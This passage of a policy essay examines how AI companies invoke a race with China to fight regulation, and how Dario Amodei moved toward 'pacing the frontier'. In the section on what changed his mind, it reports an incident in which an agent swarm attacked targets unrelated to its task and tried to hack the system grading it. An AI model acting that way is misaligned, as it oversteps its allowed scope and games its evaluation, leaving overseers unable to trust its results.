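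On copyright, Lehane writes that if Chinese developers have free access to data and American companies lose "fair use", the legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission, "the race for AI is effectively over". But American companies could pay for the works. Finding and paying the author of every web page would be impractical, so a strict rule could cut them off from a lot of data. A fixed fee set by law would let companies use the data and still give authors some money.

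The request about state laws is the hardest to justify by pointing to China. The 781 AI-related bills Lehane warns of were proposals on any subject to do with AI, and most bills never become law. He names only one example of a burdensome safety rule, California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed almost six months earlier. If Scott Alexander is even roughly right that light safety rules add about 1% to the cost of training a model, they can't do much to affect who wins the race.

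Only the restrictions on China itself need competition with China as a justification. Faster permits and quicker government purchasing would make sense even if China weren't competing, because they might help the economy, and AI companies and authors would still be in dispute over copyright.

OpenAI stood to gain from all five requests, though that doesn't make them bad policy. But Lehane leaves the public very little to decide. He assumes that American companies should build AGI soon, and he wants their cooperation with the government on safety to be "purely voluntary". He presents both regulation and dictatorship as threats to freedom, promising to protect people from autocratic powers and from "layers of laws and bureaucracy".

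### The Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project"

According to an investigation in The New Yorker, Altman told US intelligence officials from 2017 onwards that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, which summarises the investigation, reports that when officials asked for his source, Altman said only, "I've heard things." One official who looked into the claim concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project.

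These accounts became public about nine years after the events. The failure to find a secret project also doesn't prove that Altman made it up, and he may have been honestly worried, since China did publish a plan in 2017 to become a world leader in AI by 2030. But that plan was very different from a crash programme to build AGI. If the officials had believed Altman and paid, America would have started racing against a project that probably didn't exist.

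### From Facebook to the AI Action Plan

*When the chips are down*, a 2026 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces the industry's use of the race. Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts that China is racing to AGI. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of his co-authors for Transformer, covers much of the same history. Hashim edits Transformer, and its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks and until recently called Open Philanthropy. The foundation has close links with Anthropic and once gave OpenAI $30 million. It also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations that seem to have influenced President Biden's limits on chip sales to China. Its money has therefore supported both people who promoted the race claim and people who criticise it.

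In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and said that restricting uses such as facial recognition would make America fall behind them. A photographer captured his notes, which included an answer in case a senator suggested splitting up Facebook. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, quotes that answer as "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, made the same point in 2019.

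By 2021 the argument had become a lobbying campaign. A trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that several antitrust bills endangered national security. Twelve former defence and intelligence officials then signed a letter that said much the same, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies. China was fining Alibaba and Tencent and writing new data protection laws at around the same time, which complicated the lobbyists' case because it showed that the Chinese government was willing to restrain its own companies.

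The argument moved to AI after ChatGPT appeared. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines the 2023 and 2024 Senate hearings on AI oversight. The witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and they tied light regulation to rivalry between countries. Defence contractors also used the race to ask for spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI had a $249 million deal with the Defense Department.

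On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page ad in The Washington Post that read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." It linked to a letter with a five-point plan. The day before, Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers to report on safety, and DeepSeek had released R1. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 proved Trump right, because Biden had held American companies back without asking whether China would do the same. Although R1 showed that a Chinese lab had become very good, it was not evidence that safety reporting had slowed American companies down.

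In July 2025, the administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race" (Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). The plan opened by declaring that America was in a race for "global dominance in AI". It promised to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data centre construction, discourage states from regulating AI, buy more AI for the government and spread American technology abroad. Four of OpenAI's five requests have close counterparts in the plan.

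OpenAI may not have got its way by mentioning China, since Trump opposed regulation before Lehane wrote to his officials, and many other companies wanted the same things. Some of the officials had also come from the industry. Michael Kratsios, a senior technology adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", so the administration can't have taken its idea of a race straight from Aschenbrenner.

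The plan also had an effect in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when it came out. A Chinese participant said that its opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is a single remark, but it's what we would expect if talk of a race helps to create one.

### Selling chips to China or withholding them

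Companies that agree the US is in a race with China disagree about how to win it. At an event in September 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's rival AMD, wanted to keep controls on the most advanced chips but also to get American technology into more countries.

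Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about selling chips to China mainly because they define winning the race differently. If the winner is whoever builds extremely powerful AI first, every chip that China buys brings it closer to winning. If the winner is the country whose technology everybody uses, as David Sacks argues, a ban on sales gives Huawei more customers. Each company has picked the definition that suits its business, since Nvidia wants to sell chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that would use them.

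Recent events complicate both positions. If Bessent is right that China has ordered few H200 chips because it wants to develop its own, offering to sell them hasn't kept China dependent on American hardware. But American controls are probably one reason China wants its own chips so badly. Rendall and colleagues see the H200 decision as evidence that the US government hasn't consistently behaved as if it were racing either. The administration also planned to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such chips could help a country dominate the world.

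The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, calls Anthropic's position incoherent because the company wants worldwide safety rules that would need China's cooperation while trying to deny China chips. That seems too harsh, since the United States negotiated arms treaties with the Soviet Union during the Cold War while refusing to sell it advanced technology.

Congress is just as divided about what the race requires. ArcaMax reports that both parties talk about winning but use the race to support very different policies. Andy Barr, a Republican from Kentucky, warned that America was close to losing because China was building new coal-fired power stations. Another Republican, Blake Moore of Utah, worried that "we just keep saying it" without a strategy.

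Believing that America is in a race with China doesn't commit anyone to a particular policy on chips, or to opposing regulation. Biden's officials were as anxious to beat China as Trump's, and they still required safety reports. A company that uses the race to argue for deregulation also has to argue that the rules would slow America down enough to matter, and that the speed is worth more than the safety the rules would provide.

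### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes the claim that deregulation makes a country more secure. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that security is what matters. He calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and thinks it depends on the assumptions that a country gains a lasting lead by dropping its safety rules, that the rules had seriously slowed innovation, and that the lead does more for the country's security than the rules did. If these assumptions are false and every country acts on them anyway, they all give up their safeguards and none of them gains anything.

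Abiri argues that an American lead would not last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety for an advantage that disappears within months. Supporters of racing could use the same figures to argue that China is only months behind, so even a short delay could put it in front. Aschenbrenner's argument only requires America to be ahead when AI starts to improve itself. The figures are better evidence against the idea that one more year of deregulation would put America safely out of reach.

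Abiri also doubts that rules slow companies down much. He says investors prefer clear rules to uncertainty, and that environmental standards helped create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. The research he cites finds that environmental rules usually have small effects on competitiveness. But the effect depends on the kind of rule. A carmaker can meet a pollution standard by designing a better car, while an AI company that must wait three months for permission can't shorten the delay through better engineering.

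Abiri's argument about security is much better. An American model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen endangers Americans, so a rule that prevents this is worth having even if China has no such rule. It therefore doesn't raise the problem in the game above, where a country that holds back alone loses out. Abiri goes too far when he writes that racing "guarantees" somebody will deploy AGI nobody can control, but racing does make this more likely, which is enough for his argument.

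### The case against 50 sets of rules

Companies have a more practical complaint about state laws that doesn't depend on China. A developer normally releases one model to the whole country and can't easily make a different one for each state, so it has to follow the strictest rule on every point. Two states' rules may also conflict. A large company can hire more lawyers, but a startup with ten employees may not be able to. State laws also raise a democratic problem, because California's legislators can end up setting the terms for people in Ohio, who have no vote in California. Even Abiri agrees that uncertainty about liability can paralyse companies.

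This is a good argument for a single national law, but Lehane, on OpenAI's behalf, asked the federal government to shield companies from state rules on the security of advanced models if they joined a voluntary programme. Unless Congress also passed binding federal rules, those companies would have had no compulsory safety rules of this kind, state or federal. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state laws, known as federal preemption, would take an act of Congress, so elected politicians would at least have had a vote on the arrangement.

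### Taking the argument to voters

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, which would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to write to their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

The firm's co-founder, Marc Andreessen, thinks this kind of warning works. According to Responsible Statecraft, he has said that policymakers who favour regulation start talking about beating the Chinese once he brings China up. Hashim told the same magazine that experienced lobbyists talk about China a lot "because it works". Both remarks are weak evidence, since Andreessen may overrate his persuasiveness and Hashim is inferring the tactic's success from lobbyists' continued use of it.

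The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 about an AI race with China and the need to "protect America's competitive edge". Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, said that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. In 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders discussed the dangers of AI on a panel with two Chinese scientists, Kelly said that China was running a propaganda campaign to stop Americans building data centres, and that Sanders was walking right into it. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) describes other attempts to turn the backlash into a story about China, including one reported by WIRED, in which a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to present China as a threat. China may well spread such propaganda, but people who live next to a planned data centre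 have their own reasons to worry about it.

The largest sums went into elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, or committee that can spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. It promised to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". NOTUS reported that the super PAC and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, including $50.3 million for the super PAC itself. NOTUS lists Brockman, but not OpenAI, among the main donors.

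Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reports that three industry-backed Republicans won primaries in Texas and North Carolina in March, all in seats that their party was almost certain to hold. In June Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill, lost a Democratic primary in New York to Micah Lasher. AI groups on both sides had spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. Fortune (2026) reports that by then groups that wanted more room for innovation had spent $22 million, and groups that wanted more safety rules had spent nearly $28 million.

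Bores said afterwards that the real effect of the spending had been to draw attention to AI, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that by the autumn the super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million.

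*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that voters' anger about data centres helped the Democrats win Congress in November. The AI super PACs lost their biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, the rival network that wants more regulation, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign.

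The cryptocurrency industry also had super PACs, and together the two industries spent $250 million. In the twelve competitive races with a result by the morning after the election, they had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). Most of that money probably came from crypto, given how little Leading the Future had spent by late October. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) adds that the groups' overall record makes them look more successful than they were, because it includes races they were always going to win.

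These results show that money wasn't enough to save many candidates in a bad year for Republicans. They are a poor test of the argument about China, because voters had many other reasons for their choices, and a candidate can take a super PAC's money without mentioning China.

### What happened to the laws

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, as the campaign against it had wanted, but his stated reasons weren't about China. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give people a false sense of security when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it didn't account for whether a model was used in a risky setting. He also worried about holding back innovation, and his real reasons may have differed from his stated ones, but the veto is weak evidence that warnings about China persuaded him.

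A year later, in September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It is milder than SB 1047, so the industry's opposition may have had some effect. But the race with China was no less intense than it had been a year before, and California, where most of the leading AI companies are based, still regulated them.

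The companies' biggest attempt to stop state laws failed in Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have banned states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the AI race to China. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, argued that beating China should come before regulation. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates opposition to the ban, because Cruz himself voted to remove it once it was clear that it would lose. But state officials of both parties had objected to losing their own laws, and the warning about China wasn't enough to overcome their objections.

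The race claim had a clearer success with the president. On 21 May 2026 Trump was due to sign an executive order creating a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced AI models before release. The White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand. Trump said that America was leading China and that he didn't want to put that lead at risk.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who had already left his White House post, telephoned Trump that morning. He reportedly passed on fears that a voluntary review would turn into compulsory licensing, slow American companies and hand China the lead. Fortune (2026) also attributed the postponement to lobbying by technology billionaires. Some sources gave less strategic explanations. One said that Trump "just hates regulation", and some who spoke to Nextgov said that several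 chief executives couldn't come to the ceremony (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026).

The fear of licensing had some basis, since voluntary schemes do sometimes become compulsory. But the order's drafters had expected this objection and wrote that nothing in it authorised a licence or permit. Most of the order was about protecting the government's own computers. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a 90-day review would have a real drawback, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, which could have left officials with a long queue. Frazier and Rozenshtein still consider the review worthwhile, because without an agreed process the government will look at new models through private arrangements that nobody else can check.

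Not everyone who wanted to beat China opposed the order. Bessent reportedly wanted Trump to sign it, and days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for compulsory testing.

Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. It lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to the Associated Press's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). If nothing else changed, the companies had gained about two months per model. At the growth rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, effective compute rises by about three quarters in 90 days and by about a fifth in one month. But even the longer review would have delayed American sales more than American research, because a company can train its next model while officials test the last one.

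## Dario Amodei's change from "untenable" to slowing down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made versions of all three claims. In January 2026 he wrote that stopping or substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". In September, less than four months after Trump put off a voluntary review of AI models to protect America's lead over China, he proposed that the whole industry slow down.

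### Abundance, with democracies in the lead

Amodei made his case for abundance in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024. He writes about "powerful AI" rather than superintelligence, but the system he describes comes close to most definitions of superintelligence. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He suggested that it might make the economy grow by 10–20% a year, doubling it every four to seven years. He also thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. This is personal for him, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

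In the same essay he proposed an alliance of democracies that would keep the lead in AI, and he set out its rules more fully in June 2026. Under the plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, members would share chips with each other, deny them to everyone else, and make joining so attractive that less democratic countries would accept the alliance's standards. He thinks the stakes are enormous because a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

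### Why slowing down was "untenable"

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), wrote mostly about dangers, including AI that escapes control, terrorists with biological weapons, and dictators who no longer need people to carry out their orders. You might expect someone this worried to want a pause. But near the end he gave three reasons why it couldn't happen:

1. The recipe is simple. Powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power, so if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast.
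2. Authoritarian states would continue. Even if every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, these states would keep going.
3. Nothing could enforce a halt. AI is worth so much, economically and militarily, that he couldn't see how anyone would persuade those states to stop.

He added that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor, or even learned to control fire. That is about as strong as Mechanize's inevitability claim, though he also thought AI could help terrorists kill millions of people.

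Governments could slow powerful AI even if the recipe for it is simple, because the ingredients can be scarce. In the same essay, Amodei called chips and the machines that make them the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and he thought export controls could hold China back for a few years. So he did believe that governments could slow AI down, at least in another country. He even proposed a "slight moderation" at home, in which democracies would use the time gained from export controls to build AI more carefully.

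Amodei also rejected the belief that AI is bound to destroy humanity, calling it "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He didn't ask whether his own belief about slowing down might be self-fulfilling too. When the head of a leading AI company tells legislators that nobody can slow AI, they become a little less likely to try. But he left room to change his mind, writing that much stronger action might be justified if there was stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

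### From May to September

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, describes two possible futures. In one, the United States closes the loopholes in its chip controls and stops Chinese labs from training their models on the answers of American models, and by 2028 it leads China by 12 to 24 months. In the other, it does neither, and China stays a few months behind while selling cheap AI to much of the world. Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead at the time. It also cited a forecast that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

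Anthropic disliked the word "race", because it suggests a finish line after which somebody has won for good. It also warned that if the two countries were nearly level, companies would feel pressure to skip safety measures and governments would be afraid to regulate. This is close to Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead gives time to be careful, but Anthropic didn't propose using the lead to slow down.

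In June, Amodei wanted the US government to be able to block dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft. He thought much stronger measures might become necessary fairly soon, but that it was too early to adopt them.

Another report, apparently published by Anthropic in the same month, was more open to stopping. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, it discussed a pause in which leading labs in several countries would all stop at once, with some way to check that they had. A lab that paused alone would only fall behind. In practice, such a pause would have to include China. This is consistent with what Amodei wrote in January, since the pause depended on the kind of enforcement he had said was missing. But the report treated verification as a problem people might be able to solve.

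In July more than 1,100 AI company employees signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help them deliberately pace AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to headlines collected by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. Fortune (2026) quoted a company statement saying that some of Anthropic's senior leaders had also signed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told the magazine in early September that companies' temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the world needed predictable, verifiable pacing.

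The statement weakened one of the reasons Amodei had given in January. He had assumed that if one company held back, its rivals would carry on, but now many of those rivals' employees wanted all the companies to hold back together. But signing a letter is much easier than slowing down, and the signatories were asking the government to bring the slowdown about.

Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said that Coxon was right about the danger and put the risk at more than 10% within ten years (Trent, 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*). Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his new essay.

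### What changed his mind

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it.

The other was OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Amodei described a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He noted that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own, and said that every leading company should act as if this one had happened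 to it.

He also explained why he still thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense. He argued that nobody would have known what to do with the extra time, because the models of those days could do little to deceive people or attack computers. Studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can learn from them. This is a reasonable point about technical research, but governments could have used the time since 2023 to write laws and work out how to inspect data centres, neither of which required a more dangerous model.

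In January, Amodei had denied that a slowdown was possible. His two new reasons show that it would be more valuable than he had thought, but not that it is any more possible. His three earlier reasons for thinking it impossible had since changed to different degrees.

The recipe for powerful AI was as simple as before, and AI that does research probably makes it easier to follow. But the few companies that could follow it first now seemed willing to slow down together. Trent reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed with Amodei within hours.

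Amodei still expected China to continue developing AI if the democracies stopped, and he built his plan around that expectation.

Enforcing a slowdown had become easier to imagine inside the United States, where companies could let outsiders check what they were doing, but nobody had arranged similar checks with China.

### The three steps

Amodei proposed three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

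1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside experts roughly the same access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. He suggested METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and committed Anthropic to this step immediately.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult and would need the government's support.
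3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training better models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that the evaluators would confirm they had. He expects progress to "still seem fast".

### How long the lead would allow

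According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), the essay would let democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, China could pull ahead, and Amodei thinks it could then dominate them militarily.

This limit is tight. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. But in November he wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By his own figures, the democracies can't safely delay that long unless their lead grows or China slows down too.

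Chip controls are meant to widen the democracies' lead. Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. If these measures produced the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hoped for in May, the democracies could slow down for as long as he wants, though this would use up most or all of the lead. Building that lead would also take time, and Amodei fears that a dangerous swarm is only months away.

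An agreement with China would remove the limit, since neither country would lose ground. Anthropic thinks a large American lead would give the United States more influence over AI safety in China. It might, but China could also see the controls as a reason not to trust an American offer.

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what the country is supposed to be ahead in. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has better robots and AI in more of its factories, and Amodei doesn't explain how a small advantage in models becomes military domination. This matters for Amodei's plan because nobody can slow down by the size of a lead without knowing how to measure it.

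Bauschard also complains that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, yet assumes that China's AI will obey the Chinese government. That isn't quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, and that they could dominate the democracies if they kept control.

### Replies from Beijing and from China hawks

China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that America wants "technological hegemony". Stan (2026) observes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal blog post as if it were White House policy. The state-run Global Times interviewed three Chinese researchers about the essay. One of them, Xiang Ligang, called the proposal hostile because Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation but is openly trying to hold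 China back and widen America's lead. Another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

Xiang described the plan accurately. Amodei wants to restrain China and cooperate with it at the same time, and he is open about it. Xiao is also right that Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. But Amodei has argued for years that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, and he could have both motives.

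Some Western commentators had the opposite complaint. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump, whose position hadn't changed since May and who had posted repeatedly about winning on Truth Social that week.

The hawks are right that any slowdown gives China a chance to catch up, unless China slows down too. Amodei would answer that a lead only helps safety if somebody uses it to slow down. His plan needs both the chip controls, which Beijing objected to, and the slowdown, which the hawks objected to, because without the controls the lead over China would be much smaller.

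### Agreement among rivals

Altman replied on the day the essay appeared. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his post, in which he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, and promised independent evaluators the same kind of access. His reply helps with the problem Amodei had described in January, that a company which holds back alone is soon overtaken.

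An agreement between AI companies to slow down may also be illegal, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver from competition law so that companies could hold safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

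The limits on progress in Amodei's second step would be an agreement among companies to hold back, which goes well beyond several chief executives praising the same idea in public. Paying customers would get better models later, though the public might be much safer. Competition law makes it risky for companies to settle that trade-off among themselves, so they have a strong reason to ask for the government's approval. That gives elected politicians some say in how fast AI develops.

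### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) thinks the decision shouldn't belong to Amodei. Karpf, who has long analyzed technology executives' manifestos, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and believes Amodei means what he writes. But Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a market worth $30 trillion, and Karpf notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale.

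Karpf's best argument is about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks accept those supervisors because the law requires it and the government can fine banks heavily. Evaluators at Anthropic would have no such power. Karpf also asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn as much, their pay will probably come from people invested in Anthropic. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

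Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In June Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block models, and in September he called on governments to require evaluators at other companies. But until a law requires evaluators, Anthropic can end its own arrangement with them whenever it likes.

Trent is more cynical, and writes that the word "frontier" sounds like statesmanship but works "like a moat". This is partly plausible, since Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the competition between AI companies, and a slowdown that applied equally to everyone could help it stay ahead. But that motive doesn't explain as easily why Anthropic would then delay its own next model.

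### The six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) reported that embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic and that the White House had recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry. He then proposed a federal law with five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit them to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit on AI that improves itself and pace AI development more generally.

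According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wanted the law mostly to set minimum standards that states could exceed, and he didn't want it to reduce companies' liability for harm. In March 2025, OpenAI had asked for almost the reverse, a voluntary federal programme that would protect companies from state rules.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

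The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks the delay will achieve very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The main reason is probably that Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep finding better methods with help from its existing models, so the training run that starts in January should be better than one started in November would have been.

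Anthropic is also experimenting with a measure that could matter more, which is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which Lifland thinks would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. A waiting period works better than delaying the start of training because it keeps the most capable AI out of the research that would produce its successor.

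These estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the one for the six-week delay is slightly too low. But even if it is ten times too low, the delay would postpone dangerous AI by no more than about a month. The estimates also don't measure whether Anthropic's next model will be safer or harder to steal, which was the main purpose of the delay. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could matter more than the dates.

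Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time people need. Amodei wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he said little about China in the November essay. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing anyway, the United States would resume research, but as slowly as it could without losing.

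The AI Futures Project's plan is riskier than Amodei's if China uses the pause to catch up. But Amodei's is riskier if making superintelligence safe takes five years, since he has no way to get that much time without China's help. Nobody knows how long it will take, which is a good reason to start negotiating with China now, whether Amodei or the AI Futures Project is right about a pause.

### What Amodei still treats as settled

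In January Amodei thought that nobody could substantially slow AI. Eight months later he was calling for a slowdown, and the heads of three rival companies agreed with him. The main changes in that time were in what people in the industry believed about the danger and about whether their rivals would cooperate. Chips were still as hard to control, and AI was no harder to build. This counts against the view that the pace of AI is beyond human control. But the evidence is still thin, because agreeing to slow down is much easier than doing it, and Lifland estimates that Anthropic's delay amounts to a few days.

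Amodei now treats the timing of powerful AI as a choice, and he wants laws to settle many of the terms. He still thinks democracies must be the ones to build it, and that they must stay ahead of China while they slow down. In June he wrote that public worry about AI was democratic accountability "working as it should", and rejected the idea that the industry just needed better marketing. In September he wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate.

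Amodei still firmly opposed a halt to building powerful AI in November. He wrote that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. He added that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". Under that promise, Anthropic decides when the danger has become too great. People who reached that conclusion sooner would have to convince the company or get a law passed, and even then they could expect Amodei to reply that other countries would carry on.

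## The critics' charge that these messages close off public choice

James O'Sullivan, who lectures on technology and culture at University College Cork, thinks AI companies should never have had the kind of authority that Amodei's promise leaves with Anthropic, and that they gained it largely by talking about superintelligence. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), he argues that people who accept superintelligence as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it and leave the decision to the builders.

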